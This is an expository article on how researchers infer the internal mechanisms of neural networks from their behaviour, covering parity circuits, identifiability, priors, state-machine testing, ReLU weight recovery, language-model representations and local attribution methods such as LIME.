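# Priors and hypothesis constraints in inferring the internal mechanisms of neural networks from behaviour

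## The problem of inferring a mechanism from behaviour

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function computed in stages, called layers. The input, such as an image or a piece of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes those sums through a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer produces the output. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting them in small steps until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. The engineers therefore know what task they trained the network to do, but not how it computes its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find this out.

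Behaviour is what an observer can record of a network. In the narrow sense, this means its outputs for given inputs; in the wider sense, it also includes its activations and its responses to interventions. A mechanism consists of the internal variables, and the causal steps between them, by which the network turns inputs into outputs. Inferring a mechanism from behaviour is hard because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that this matters in practice because, of two models with identical outputs, one may rely on features that hold up in unfamiliar conditions and the other on shortcuts that fail there.

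Researchers can inspect every weight in a neural network but still have to infer its mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain this gap with three levels of description from David Marr's 1982 work. The computational level covers what a machine computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers their physical realisation. Researchers know a network's implementation down to each multiplication, and they usually know its task, but they lack a description at the algorithmic level.

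### One task, two mechanisms

Computing the parity of three bits is a task small enough to work through in full. The output is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

A running XOR solves the task. XOR, or "exclusive or", is the operation on two bits that gives 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. The mechanism stores one bit, initially 0, and replaces it with the XOR of that bit and each new digit. The final bit is the answer. Another mechanism solves the task by keeping a running total of the digits and checking at the end whether it is odd.

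| First two bits | State of the running XOR | State of the counter | Output if the third bit is 0 | Output if the third bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The two columns on the right cover all eight inputs and hold for both mechanisms. The mechanisms differ in the last row, where the running XOR is in the same state after 00 and 11, but the counter is at 0 after 00 and at 2 after 11.

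The counter and the running XOR are more similar than they look. The last binary digit of the count always equals the bit that the running XOR keeps. For example, a count of 2 is "10" in binary, and the XOR bit at that point is 0. In this sense, a counter is a running XOR that also keeps a second digit, which never affects the output.

### Three kinds of observation

Suppose a researcher has a trained network that gets all eight inputs right and wants to know which of the two mechanisms it uses. Outputs alone can't show this, because there are only eight inputs and both mechanisms get them all right. Testing longer strings wouldn't help either, because an XOR and an unlimited counter agree on those as well.

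The researcher can also use an interchange intervention, which replaces some of a network's activations on one input, the base, with its activations on another, the donor, and then lets the computation continue to the output. Suppose the base is 110, the donor is any string that begins with 00, and the whole state is replaced after the second bit. In a running XOR this replaces a 0 with a 0, while in a counter it replaces a 2 with a 0, so the counter's final total is 0 instead of 2, but both totals are even and the output doesn't change. Across all 32 combinations of the eight base strings and four donor beginnings, both mechanisms return the parity of the donor's first two bits and the base's third, so these exchanges cannot distinguish them.

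The remaining option is to record the activations. If the network's complete state is the same after 00 as after 11, the network is not a counter, because the later steps cannot recover the difference. If the two states differ, counting looks more likely, but only if we assume that different activations mean a different value of the variable that the mechanism stores. The network could equally store only the XOR bit and represent the same value with several activation patterns, one for each way of arriving at it.

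A trained network can keep separate internal states for inputs that its task treats as equivalent. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence symbol by symbol and updates an internal state, on the parity of all binary strings up to length 10. The network also gave correct answers on much longer strings, up to the 10,000 symbols they tested. They treated each distinct vector of activations as a state and followed the states through training. The network began with a separate state for every string, in effect a lookup tree, and then states merged. All 103,460 pairs that merged required the same output whatever symbols came next. But many such pairs never merged, especially those for short strings, and the finished network had far more states than the two that parity requires. When van Rossem and Saxe merged the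 redundant states by a standard procedure, they got the two-state running XOR. We should therefore expect separate activations for strings as short as 00 and 11, so finding them is weak evidence that a network counts 1s.

Interventions are better at showing where in a network a variable sits. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks trained on running parity. They swapped in the donor's activations for every possible set of hidden units and checked whether the output followed the donor's parity. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one, a difference that accuracy could not reveal because all 30 networks scored 100%.

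In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl orders causal questions in three layers: association, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Data from a lower layer generally don't settle a question from a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply this scheme to a language model that refuses some requests. If the activations at a layer predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. She can test the effect of changing the activations, but a change in the refusal rate shows only that the intervention has this effect under the tested conditions, not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism.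 In a pilot annotation of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports, though they add that verbs such as "encodes" are ambiguous and that the field's vocabulary is young.

Pearl's order ranks kinds of question, though, and doesn't rank methods by how well they separate two given mechanisms. In the parity case, recording the internal states can rule out the counter, but exchanging whole states cannot. The researcher reads the result of an exchange at the output, and the counter's extra digit never reaches the output.

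### Constraints and priors

The conclusion drawn from such evidence depends on the method's hypothesis class, which is the set of mechanisms or explanatory models that the method can return. If the class contains only the running XOR and the counter, separate activations after 00 and 11 imply the counter. If the class also contains the lookup tree, the same activations are no longer enough, because the tree also separates 00 from 11. Distinguishing the tree from the counter requires comparing the activations after 01 and 10, which the tree separates and the counter does not. If the class also contains a running XOR with redundant states, even that comparison settles little.

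A mechanism is identifiable from a given kind of data when it is the only hypothesis in the class, up to stated symmetries such as a renumbering of the units, that agrees with all possible data of that kind. If a mechanism is not identifiable in this sense, even infinitely many trials of the same kind would not settle which hypothesis is correct. They could only narrow the candidates to what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class, a group of hypotheses that no available interaction with the model can distinguish. The running XOR, the counter and the tree form one such class when only outputs are observed.

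To get from the group to a single member, a researcher has two instruments. A hard constraint is a rule that excludes some hypotheses whatever the data say, for example "no mechanism with more than two states". A prior is a ranking or a probability over hypotheses that the researcher fixes before seeing the data. Bayes' rule shows how a prior and the data combine. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and data D it reads, in the form of odds:

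$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The posterior odds of two hypotheses are their prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each hypothesis makes the data. A running XOR and a counter both give the eight correct outputs with probability 1, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Someone who starts at three to one in favour of the XOR is still at three to one after testing all eight inputs, even after repeating them a thousand times.

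He and colleagues constructed a noisy version of this situation. A recurrent network of four parity units and a chain without recurrence give the same distribution of outputs for every input at the moment the experimenter reads the output, so any number of input-output trials at that moment leaves the likelihood ratio at 1. Recording one interior unit, with a sensor error of 0.10, brings the expected evidence to 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four. The prior still matters, but more recordings can outweigh it. Evidence of 20 to 1 turns even odds into 20 to 1 and odds of 1 to 100 into 1 to 5, and a second batch of the same strength turns the latter into 4 to 1 in favour.

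The same arithmetic shows how excluding a hypothesis differs from ranking it low. A mechanism with prior odds of one to a million needs five batches of 20-to-1 evidence to come out ahead, but one with prior probability zero stays at zero, since zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. When two mechanisms have equal likelihoods, however, ranking one low is as final as excluding it, because no evidence can change their relative odds.

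A wrong constraint can also go undetected. Suppose a method can return only counters. Its counters fit the outputs perfectly, so a researcher who never records activations gets no warning. Only a recording that showed identical states after 00 and 11 would rule out every hypothesis the method can return.

Inductive bias is everything in a method, including hard constraints and priors, that makes it favour one hypothesis over another that fits equally well. Examples include the order in which a search goes through candidates and stopping at the first circuit that passes. For most methods, researchers state only part of this bias. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that even researchers who try to study networks from the bottom up, "without a priori theories", choose which components to examine,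 at what level of abstraction, and which behaviours to count as responses. These choices are unavoidable because nobody can explore the whole space of possibilities. Vilas and colleagues ask researchers to make their assumptions explicit so that others can test them.

### The question in dispute

What, beyond fit, entitles a researcher to name one mechanism rather than another, and does she need to name only one?

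One view is that constraints are necessary because any hypothesis would fit without them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be interpreted as implementing any algorithm if the alignment map, the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables, can be arbitrarily complex.

A second answer is that a useful explanation need not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) enumerated the candidate explanations of very small networks and found many that passed every test. It describes a pragmatic stance on which an explanation only has to support prediction or control. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally distinct circuits with identical functions in larger models, Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.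 *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, see no reason to expect one true decomposition, since biologists and neuroscientists also describe a system at several levels and pick the level that suits their purpose. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the point formally, noting that a different level of abstraction gives a different interpretation of the same circuit and that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself.

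This second answer partly resolves the parity case, because the running XOR is a correct, coarser description of a counter. But a network with the same state after 00 and 11 is not a counter at any level of description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly hold that an explanation must match a model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, and that the model contains one idealised explanation for it to match. Joshi and colleagues object to the pragmatic stance on practical grounds. They argue that success on a test carries over to new conditions only if the evidence has ruled out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail in those conditions. Their example is edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question.

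The third answer is to test a single claim about the mechanism rather than infer the whole mechanism. He and colleagues show that an experimenter can do this with a guaranteed error rate and without any prior, though somebody must still specify which mechanisms would make the claim false.

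## What inputs and outputs alone can determine

The parity task had eight inputs, so a researcher could try every one. Most systems accept far more inputs than anyone can try. For these systems, the observed outputs leave open both how the system would behave on untested inputs and what mechanism produces its behaviour. Assumptions about the system can settle how it would behave on those inputs and sometimes part of its mechanism.

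### Moore's theorem

In 1956 Edward Moore studied sequential machines, which have a finite number of internal states. Such a machine reads one input symbol at a time, emits an output symbol and moves to its next state by a fixed rule. The running XOR is a sequential machine with two states. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but different results in another.

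Such a machine is easy to build. If the longest input sequence in the experiment had n symbols, a copy of the original with an added step counter can change its output at step n + 1. The copy needs more states than the original, but only finitely many. For example, a machine that first gives a wrong output at symbol 10,001 would have passed all of van Rossem and Saxe's parity tests.

Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, notes that finite observation can put a lower bound on the number of a machine's states but never an upper bound. If a box responds differently to the same digit after 0 and after 1, it has at least two states, but no finite set of trials shows that it has only two. Fields adds that one can still propose and test a two-state model under Moore's theorem, but the observations cannot show that the model is complete. Preferring the smallest machine that fits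 the observations is therefore an assumption.

A combination lock shows that a machine with few states can take many tests to identify. Suppose a box has ten digit keys and a reset button, and opens only after one particular sequence of k digits. It counts how many correct digits it has received in a row, and a wrong digit sends the count back to zero. No sequence shorter than k digits distinguishes this lock from a box that never opens. To rule out such a lock, an experimenter has to try all 10^k codes. Typing one long string without resets still takes at least 10^k keystrokes, because each keystroke completes at most one new sequence of k digits. The lock needs only k states, one for each possible count. Going from four digits to ten adds six states but raises the number of codes from 10,000 to ten billion.

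### Testing with a bound on the number of states

Moore's result concerns a completely unknown machine. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) notes that if the machine is known to have at most m states and the set of outputs is also finite, only finitely many machines are possible, and a finite test suite can detect every departure from a specification. Any machine that behaves differently from the specification does so on some finite input, so one such input per wrong machine is enough. If the outputs can take infinitely many values, the set of possible machines is infinite even with a bound on the states.

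M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 published a recipe for such a suite, now called the W-method. The tester has a specification with n states, none of them redundant, and a box with at most m states. Each test starts from a reset and joins three strings:

$$P\cdot\{\text{all input strings of length } 0 \text{ to } e\}\cdot W,\qquad e=m-n$$

The strings in P take the specification to each of its states and through each transition out of that state. For any two states of the specification, W contains a string to which they respond differently, so the responses to W identify the state. The strings in the middle are there to reach the e extra states that the box may have.

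For parity, let the box output the running parity after every digit. The specification is the running XOR, which has two states, so n is 2. P consists of the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11. W needs only the string 0, because the XOR responds to it with 0 from one state and 1 from the other. If the box has at most two states, e is zero, and removing tests contained in longer ones leaves 00, 100 and 110. A box with at most two states that gives the right outputs for all eight digits in these tests must be a running XOR, so it will be right on strings of any length.

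The cost grows quickly as the bound loosens. With I as the set of input symbols, *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the number of tests as

$$O\left(n^2\,|I|^{\,e+1}\right)$$

so each extra state that the tester allows for multiplies the number by the size of the input alphabet. In the parity case the suite has 3 × 2^e tests, which is 3,072 for a bound of 12 states and over three million for a bound of 22. The lock explains why no cleverer method could avoid this growth. A tester whose specification is the box that never opens, and who allows for k states, has to rule out every k-digit lock and therefore has to try all 10^k codes.

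Allowing more states also weakens the conclusion. If the tester allows only two, she can identify both the function and the mechanism from the three strings. If she allows 12, she can establish only that the box computes parity, because a counter that returns to 0 after 11 also passes every test.

By Moore's theorem, the bound on the number of states can't come from the same experiments. It has to come from knowledge of how the machine was built, and for neural networks that knowledge is usually too weak to help. For example, four hidden units that each store a 32-bit number have at most 2^128 joint states, a bound too large for any test suite to use. Algorithms that learn a state machine from queries need a similar bound, or someone who can confirm a correct guess.

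Even complete knowledge of the outputs would not identify the mechanism. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, set out the relevant construction. Two states x and y of a system count as equivalent if they lead to the same output after every possible input string w:

$$x\sim y \iff b_x(w)=b_y(w)\ \text{ for all } w$$

Here b_x(w) is the output when the system starts in state x and reads w. Merging equivalent states gives a smallest machine, which is the same for any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour. For parity it is the two-state XOR, whether the original system was an XOR, a counter or a lookup tree. Kanai and Ma, writing about consciousness, consider the smallest machine an incomplete description because a lookup table, a recurrent network and a feed-forward network with the same outputs all reduce to it. They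 propose adding internal interventions and measurements to the data.

### Response times in psychology

Psychologists met the same difficulty when they tried to infer mental processes from behaviour. They could also measure response times, which they hoped would reveal the steps behind a response. In a 1966 experiment, Saul Sternberg had people memorise a short list of digits and then decide whether a new digit was on it. Each additional digit added about 38 milliseconds to their response time. The natural interpretation is that people compare the new digit with those on the list serially, one at a time.

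James Townsend showed in the early 1970s that parallel models can produce the same response times as serial ones. Suppose each comparison in the serial model takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 38 milliseconds. In the parallel model, all comparisons run at once but share a fixed capacity, so with four items left, each advances at a quarter of full speed. The wait until one of the four finishes is again exponential with a mean of 38 milliseconds. The remaining three then share the capacity, and the next wait has the same distribution. If the serial model takes the items in random order, the two models predict the same distribution of response times, not just the same averages.

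One remedy is the factorial method that Townsend and Georgie Nozawa published in 1995, in which the experimenter slows the processing of each item separately, for instance by making it harder to see. Ignoring random variation, suppose that an item normally takes 200 milliseconds to process and a degraded one takes 300, and that the person must finish both items.

| Items degraded | Serial processing | Parallel processing |
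|---|---|---|
| Neither | 400 ms | 200 ms |
| One | 500 ms | 300 ms |
| Both | 600 ms | 300 ms |

Degrading the second item adds another 100 milliseconds in the serial case and nothing in the parallel case. This comparison assumes selective influence, which means that degrading an item affects only the processing of that item. Without this assumption, a serial model can again reproduce the parallel column by letting each item's processing time depend on the state of the other item. The experiment therefore helps because it adds a constraint as well as new data.

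John Anderson argued in 1978 for a more general limit. Psychologists at the time disagreed about whether the mind stores images in a picture-like form or as sentence-like propositions. Anderson argued that either kind of theory can imitate the other by changing the processes that operate on the stored material. For example, a propositional theory can include processes that translate a proposition into a picture, operate on it as the pictorial theory would, and translate the result back. This works as long as both forms preserve the same distinctions. He concluded that behaviour could not settle the question without decisive physiological data, though theorists might still prefer one account for its parsimony or efficiency. Critics, including Zenon Pylyshyn, replied that the translation may itself take time and resources, so the imitation might not match the response times or be a plausible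 account of a mind. This objection is a serious one, but it relies on assumptions about which mental operations take little time and few resources.

### Recovering the weights of a network

For some networks of ReLU neurons, outputs determine much more than these results suggest. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network therefore computes a function made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off.

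Take a network with one input x and one hidden neuron that computes ReLU(x − 2), whose output the network multiplies by 3. The function is flat up to x = 2 and then rises with slope 3. An observer who can query any input can find the kink and the slope, which determine the weights except for their scale, because ReLU(3x − 6) multiplied by 1 is the same function. In general, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. So does renumbering the neurons in a layer. A ReLU network's weights are therefore called identifiable if its inputs and outputs determine them up to permutation and rescaling.

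*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) extends this idea to networks with many inputs and layers. A neuron in the first layer switches along a hyperplane, a flat surface through the input space. A neuron in a later layer switches along a surface that bends wherever it crosses the surface of a neuron in an earlier layer.

The algorithm queries the network along random lines and finds kinks by binary search. Around each kink it locates further kinks, fits a hyperplane to them, and checks distant points on that hyperplane. If the kink continues there without bending, the hyperplane belongs to a first-layer neuron, and its equation gives that neuron's weights up to scale and sign. For the next layer, the algorithm follows a bent surface to where it crosses surfaces it has already found. The size of the bend at a crossing gives the weight between the two neurons,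 and the same measurements determine the missing signs. The observer must know what kind of network she is querying, but not the number of layers or neurons, which the procedure recovers.

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The network is fully connected and piecewise linear | Pooling layers introduce kinks of their own, and smooth neurons have no kinks |
| The observer can query any input and read the exact output | Noise added to the output defeats the method |
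| Every switch of a neuron changes the function (the "Linear Regions Assumption") | Some neurons switch without leaving a kink |
| The surfaces of any two connected neurons cross | The algorithm cannot measure the weight between them |
| The weights lie outside a set of measure zero | Exact coincidences among the weights can hide a bend |

Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that the fourth assumption fails for a set of networks of positive measure, so the exceptions are not negligible. For example, if one neuron is always off when another is on, a small change to the weight between them has no effect on the output, so no experiment on outputs could determine that weight. In their experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors, though they missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights.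 The networks were small, with most layers ten neurons wide, and some had been trained to recognise handwritten digits. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) lists several later attacks, up to 2024, that also recover weights by locating these bent surfaces.

Mathematicians have since asked which networks have a unique set of weights, and they have a fairly complete answer for a single hidden layer. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), Petzka and colleagues proved in 2020 that permutation and rescaling are the only ambiguities unless two neurons switch at exactly the same place. For example, both neurons in ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x) switch at x = 2. Their kinks cancel, so the function equals x − 2 for every x. ReLU(x − 7) − ReLU(7 − x) + 5 is the same straight line, but its neurons switch at x =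 7.

For deeper networks, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of weight settings that the function determines uniquely, up to permutation and rescaling. The number of independent ways to vary the function of such an architecture is therefore the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 weights and biases, so its function can vary in 10 independent ways. The other three correspond to rescaling each hidden neuron, which leaves the function unchanged.

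"Most" in their title refers to architectures. An open set has positive volume, but it may be small, and the theorem doesn't show that training produces networks in it. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of networks whose weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though removing any neuron would change it. Finding the smallest network of a given shape therefore doesn't guarantee finding a unique one. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that no general description of these ambiguities was known for networks with more than one hidden layer.

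### What next-token probabilities determine

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. In its last step, it compares a vector f(x), its representation of the text x, with a vector g(y) for each token y:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(f(x)\cdot g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(f(x)\cdot g(y')\right)}$$

The products f(x)·g(y) are the logits. Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that if two models give identical probabilities for every text and every token, and meet a condition called diversity, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear map. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem and its conditions. Diversity means that the vectors f(x) span all M dimensions of the representation space after a fixed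 reference vector is subtracted from each, and that the same holds for the vectors g(y). This is easy to satisfy when there are many more tokens than dimensions, as in GPT-2, which has roughly 50,000 tokens.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms and subtracting the value for a reference token y₀ removes the denominator:

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)=f(x)\cdot\left(g(y)-g(y_0)\right)$$

Choose M tokens for which the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make them the columns of a matrix L. Let f′ and L′ be the corresponding quantities in the other model. Because the left-hand sides agree, so do the right-hand sides:

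$$L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x),\qquad\text{hence}\qquad f(x)=A\,f'(x)\ \text{ with }\ A=L^{-\top}L'^{\top}$$

The matrix A is the same for every text. The two models can have different architectures before the last layer, but their representations must have the same number of dimensions.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, drop the diversity condition and characterise all models that share a distribution. They show that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all of these models or in none. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Where the theorem of Roeder and colleagues applies, this property carries over from one model to another because their representations are related by an invertible linear map, which keeps parallel lines parallel. Such a map need not preserve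 lengths or angles, so two directions that are perpendicular in one model may be nearly parallel in another with the same outputs.

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same distribution, so the theorem matters in practice only if its conclusion still roughly holds when the distributions differ slightly. Nielsen and colleagues found that this depends on how one measures the difference. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average gap between the log-probabilities that two models give to the outputs of one of them. It is closely related to the loss that training minimises. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models whose KL divergence is arbitrarily small but whose representations no linear map can bring close together.

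In the construction, each label has a vector of length ρ, and the second model has the same vectors but assigns them to different labels. Both models place each input nearest to its correct label, but they differ in which wrong labels are close to it. As ρ grows, both models give the correct label a probability close to 1, so the probabilities of the wrong labels shrink towards zero, as does the KL divergence between the models. The representations don't become any more similar. In the table, a mean canonical correlation of 1 would indicate that one representation is a linear transformation of the other.

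| ρ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one training run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, which is not small, and because their representations had only two dimensions, which forces the ten classes to be arranged in a circle. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar distributions and representations, so large models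 may be less affected by the problem than the worst case suggests.

The paper also defines a distance, based on the variance of differences in log-probability, that does limit how dissimilar the representations can be. For the CIFAR-10 models, however, the limit was too loose to imply anything. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replace it with a simpler one, the root mean squared difference between the two models' logits. If this distance is small enough, the representations are close to linearly related. They also show that KL divergence can stand in for the logit distance when no token ever has a probability below some τ:

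$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}$$

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.001 then guarantees only that the squared logit distance is below about 23,000.

The difference matters for distillation, in which engineers train a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained image-classifying students either to match the teacher's logits or to minimise KL divergence. The students that matched logits preserved the teacher's representations better, and a simple linear classifier could recover more of the teacher's concepts from those students' representations. An observer who sees only sampled outputs has less information than either kind of student. The logits of improbable tokens reveal much about the representation, but a token with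 a probability of one in a million appears on average once in a million samples.

All of this concerns the last layer. In 2025 Nielsen and colleagues described identifiability for earlier layers as an open problem. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) claims the first general result for representations at any layer. The result requires that later layers neither magnify nor shrink small differences between activations beyond fixed factors. It therefore does not cover distinctions that later layers erase, such as the parity counter's second digit.

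*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) shows that two language models with similar logits respond in nearly the same way to small changes in each input token. The theorem assumes that these sensitivities vary smoothly and that the models' logits stay close even for slightly shifted input vectors that no actual text produces. It does not determine the steps between input and output, because sensitivity to an input is itself a relation between the two.

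### From weights to an explanation

Someone who recovers a network's weights from its outputs has only what the engineers who trained it already have. In Marr's terms, she knows the implementation but not yet the algorithm. Van Rossem and Saxe were in the same position with their parity network until they merged its redundant states.

The recovered weights are also unique only within the class of networks that the method covers. Suppose a ReLU network has output y. Adding a layer that computes ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), then subtracting the second from the first, gives a deeper network with the same function. The two new neurons switch at y = 0 without producing a kink, so the deeper network violates the Linear Regions Assumption and Rolnick and Körding's theorem does not apply to it. The assumption is a hard constraint on the candidate networks, and outputs alone cannot confirm that it holds.

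Under linear identifiability, the output distribution also doesn't determine a particular set of axes in the representation space, because the matrix A can be any invertible matrix. A researcher who calls individual directions the model's concepts has to justify that choice with something other than the model's outputs.

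## Explaining a network by fitting a simpler model

Researchers who want an explanation that is easier to read than a network's weights often fit a simpler model to its behaviour. They choose a class of simple models, find the member whose outputs come closest to the network's, and read the explanation off that member. Such a stand-in model might be a weighted sum of the inputs, a machine with a few states or a known statistical procedure. If f is the network and 𝒢 is the class, the stand-in is

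$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim P}\ \ell\big(f(x),g(x)\big)$$

where P is the distribution of inputs on which the researcher compares the two models, and ℓ measures the gap between their outputs. The class is a hard constraint. The minimisation returns some member of 𝒢 for any network whatever, so the only warning that the class is wrong is a large remaining error, and only on inputs that P covers.

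*Interpretable machine learning* (2019) uses "model-based interpretability" to mean making the predictive model itself simple enough to read, which is different from fitting a simpler model to a network. A bank does the former when it fits a short scorecard to its records of past loans. If it instead trains a network on those records and then fits a scorecard to the network's decisions, it is explaining the network post hoc, or after the fact. The paper also separates predictive accuracy, which is how well a model fits the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. A scorecard fitted to the loan records may predict worse than a network, but its descriptive accuracy is high because the model can be read directly. A scorecard fitted to the network's decisions leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so only the scorecard's descriptive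 accuracy is in doubt.

### Linear models around a single input

No weighted sum of the inputs will match a large network everywhere, but one may match it near a particular input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on this basis. For an input x it solves

$$\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

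Each z is an altered copy of x, such as a sentence with some words removed. The weight π_x(z) is larger for copies closer to x, and the penalty Ω(g) grows with the number of features g uses. LIME samples neighbouring inputs, records the network's predictions for them, fits a sparse linear model, and treats the features with large coefficients as important (*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, 2019).

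Suppose a classifier of film reviews reads the phrase "not bad" and gives these probabilities that the review is positive:

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| not | 0.4 |
| neither | 0.5 |

If all four versions count equally and there is no sparsity penalty, the best linear model gives "not" a weight of 0.3 and "bad" a weight of 0. The weight for "bad" is 0 because removing the word lowers the probability by 0.4 when "not" is present and raises it by 0.4 when "not" is absent. If the researcher drops the empty version, which is furthest from the original phrase, the linear model fits the other three exactly, with weights of 0.7 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad", but it predicts a probability of −0.3 for the empty version. The weight given to "bad" therefore depends on which versions the researcher includes.

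Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common attribution methods, which assign a number to each input feature, all fit a linear model to the network near a given input x. The methods differ in the altered inputs they use and in whether the linear model has to match the network's outputs or its gradients (the slopes of the output with respect to each input feature).

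| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Random sets of features switched off, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features switched off, weighted by a rule from game theory | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Outputs |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Gradients |
| Vanilla Gradients | Vanishingly small Gaussian noise added | Gradients |
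| Integrated Gradients | All features scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | All features scaled by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |

For "not bad", KernelSHAP gives the weights 0.3 and 0, while Occlusion gives 0.7 and 0.4.

No choice of neighbourhood is best for every purpose, as Han and colleagues prove in what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model achieves over all inputs:

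$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{x}\ \ell\big(f(x),g(x)\big)$$

By this definition, every linear model has an error of at least d on some input. An explanation may fit one neighbourhood well, but it will still have an error of at least d in any neighbourhood that contains this input. The theorem is trivial if d is zero, which means that the network itself is linear.

Han and colleagues use this exception as a test. If the network belongs to the class of simpler models, a good method should return the network itself. On continuous inputs, Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by its input, so for an output of 2x at x = 3 they give 6 instead of 2. The test is minimal because real networks rarely belong to that class.

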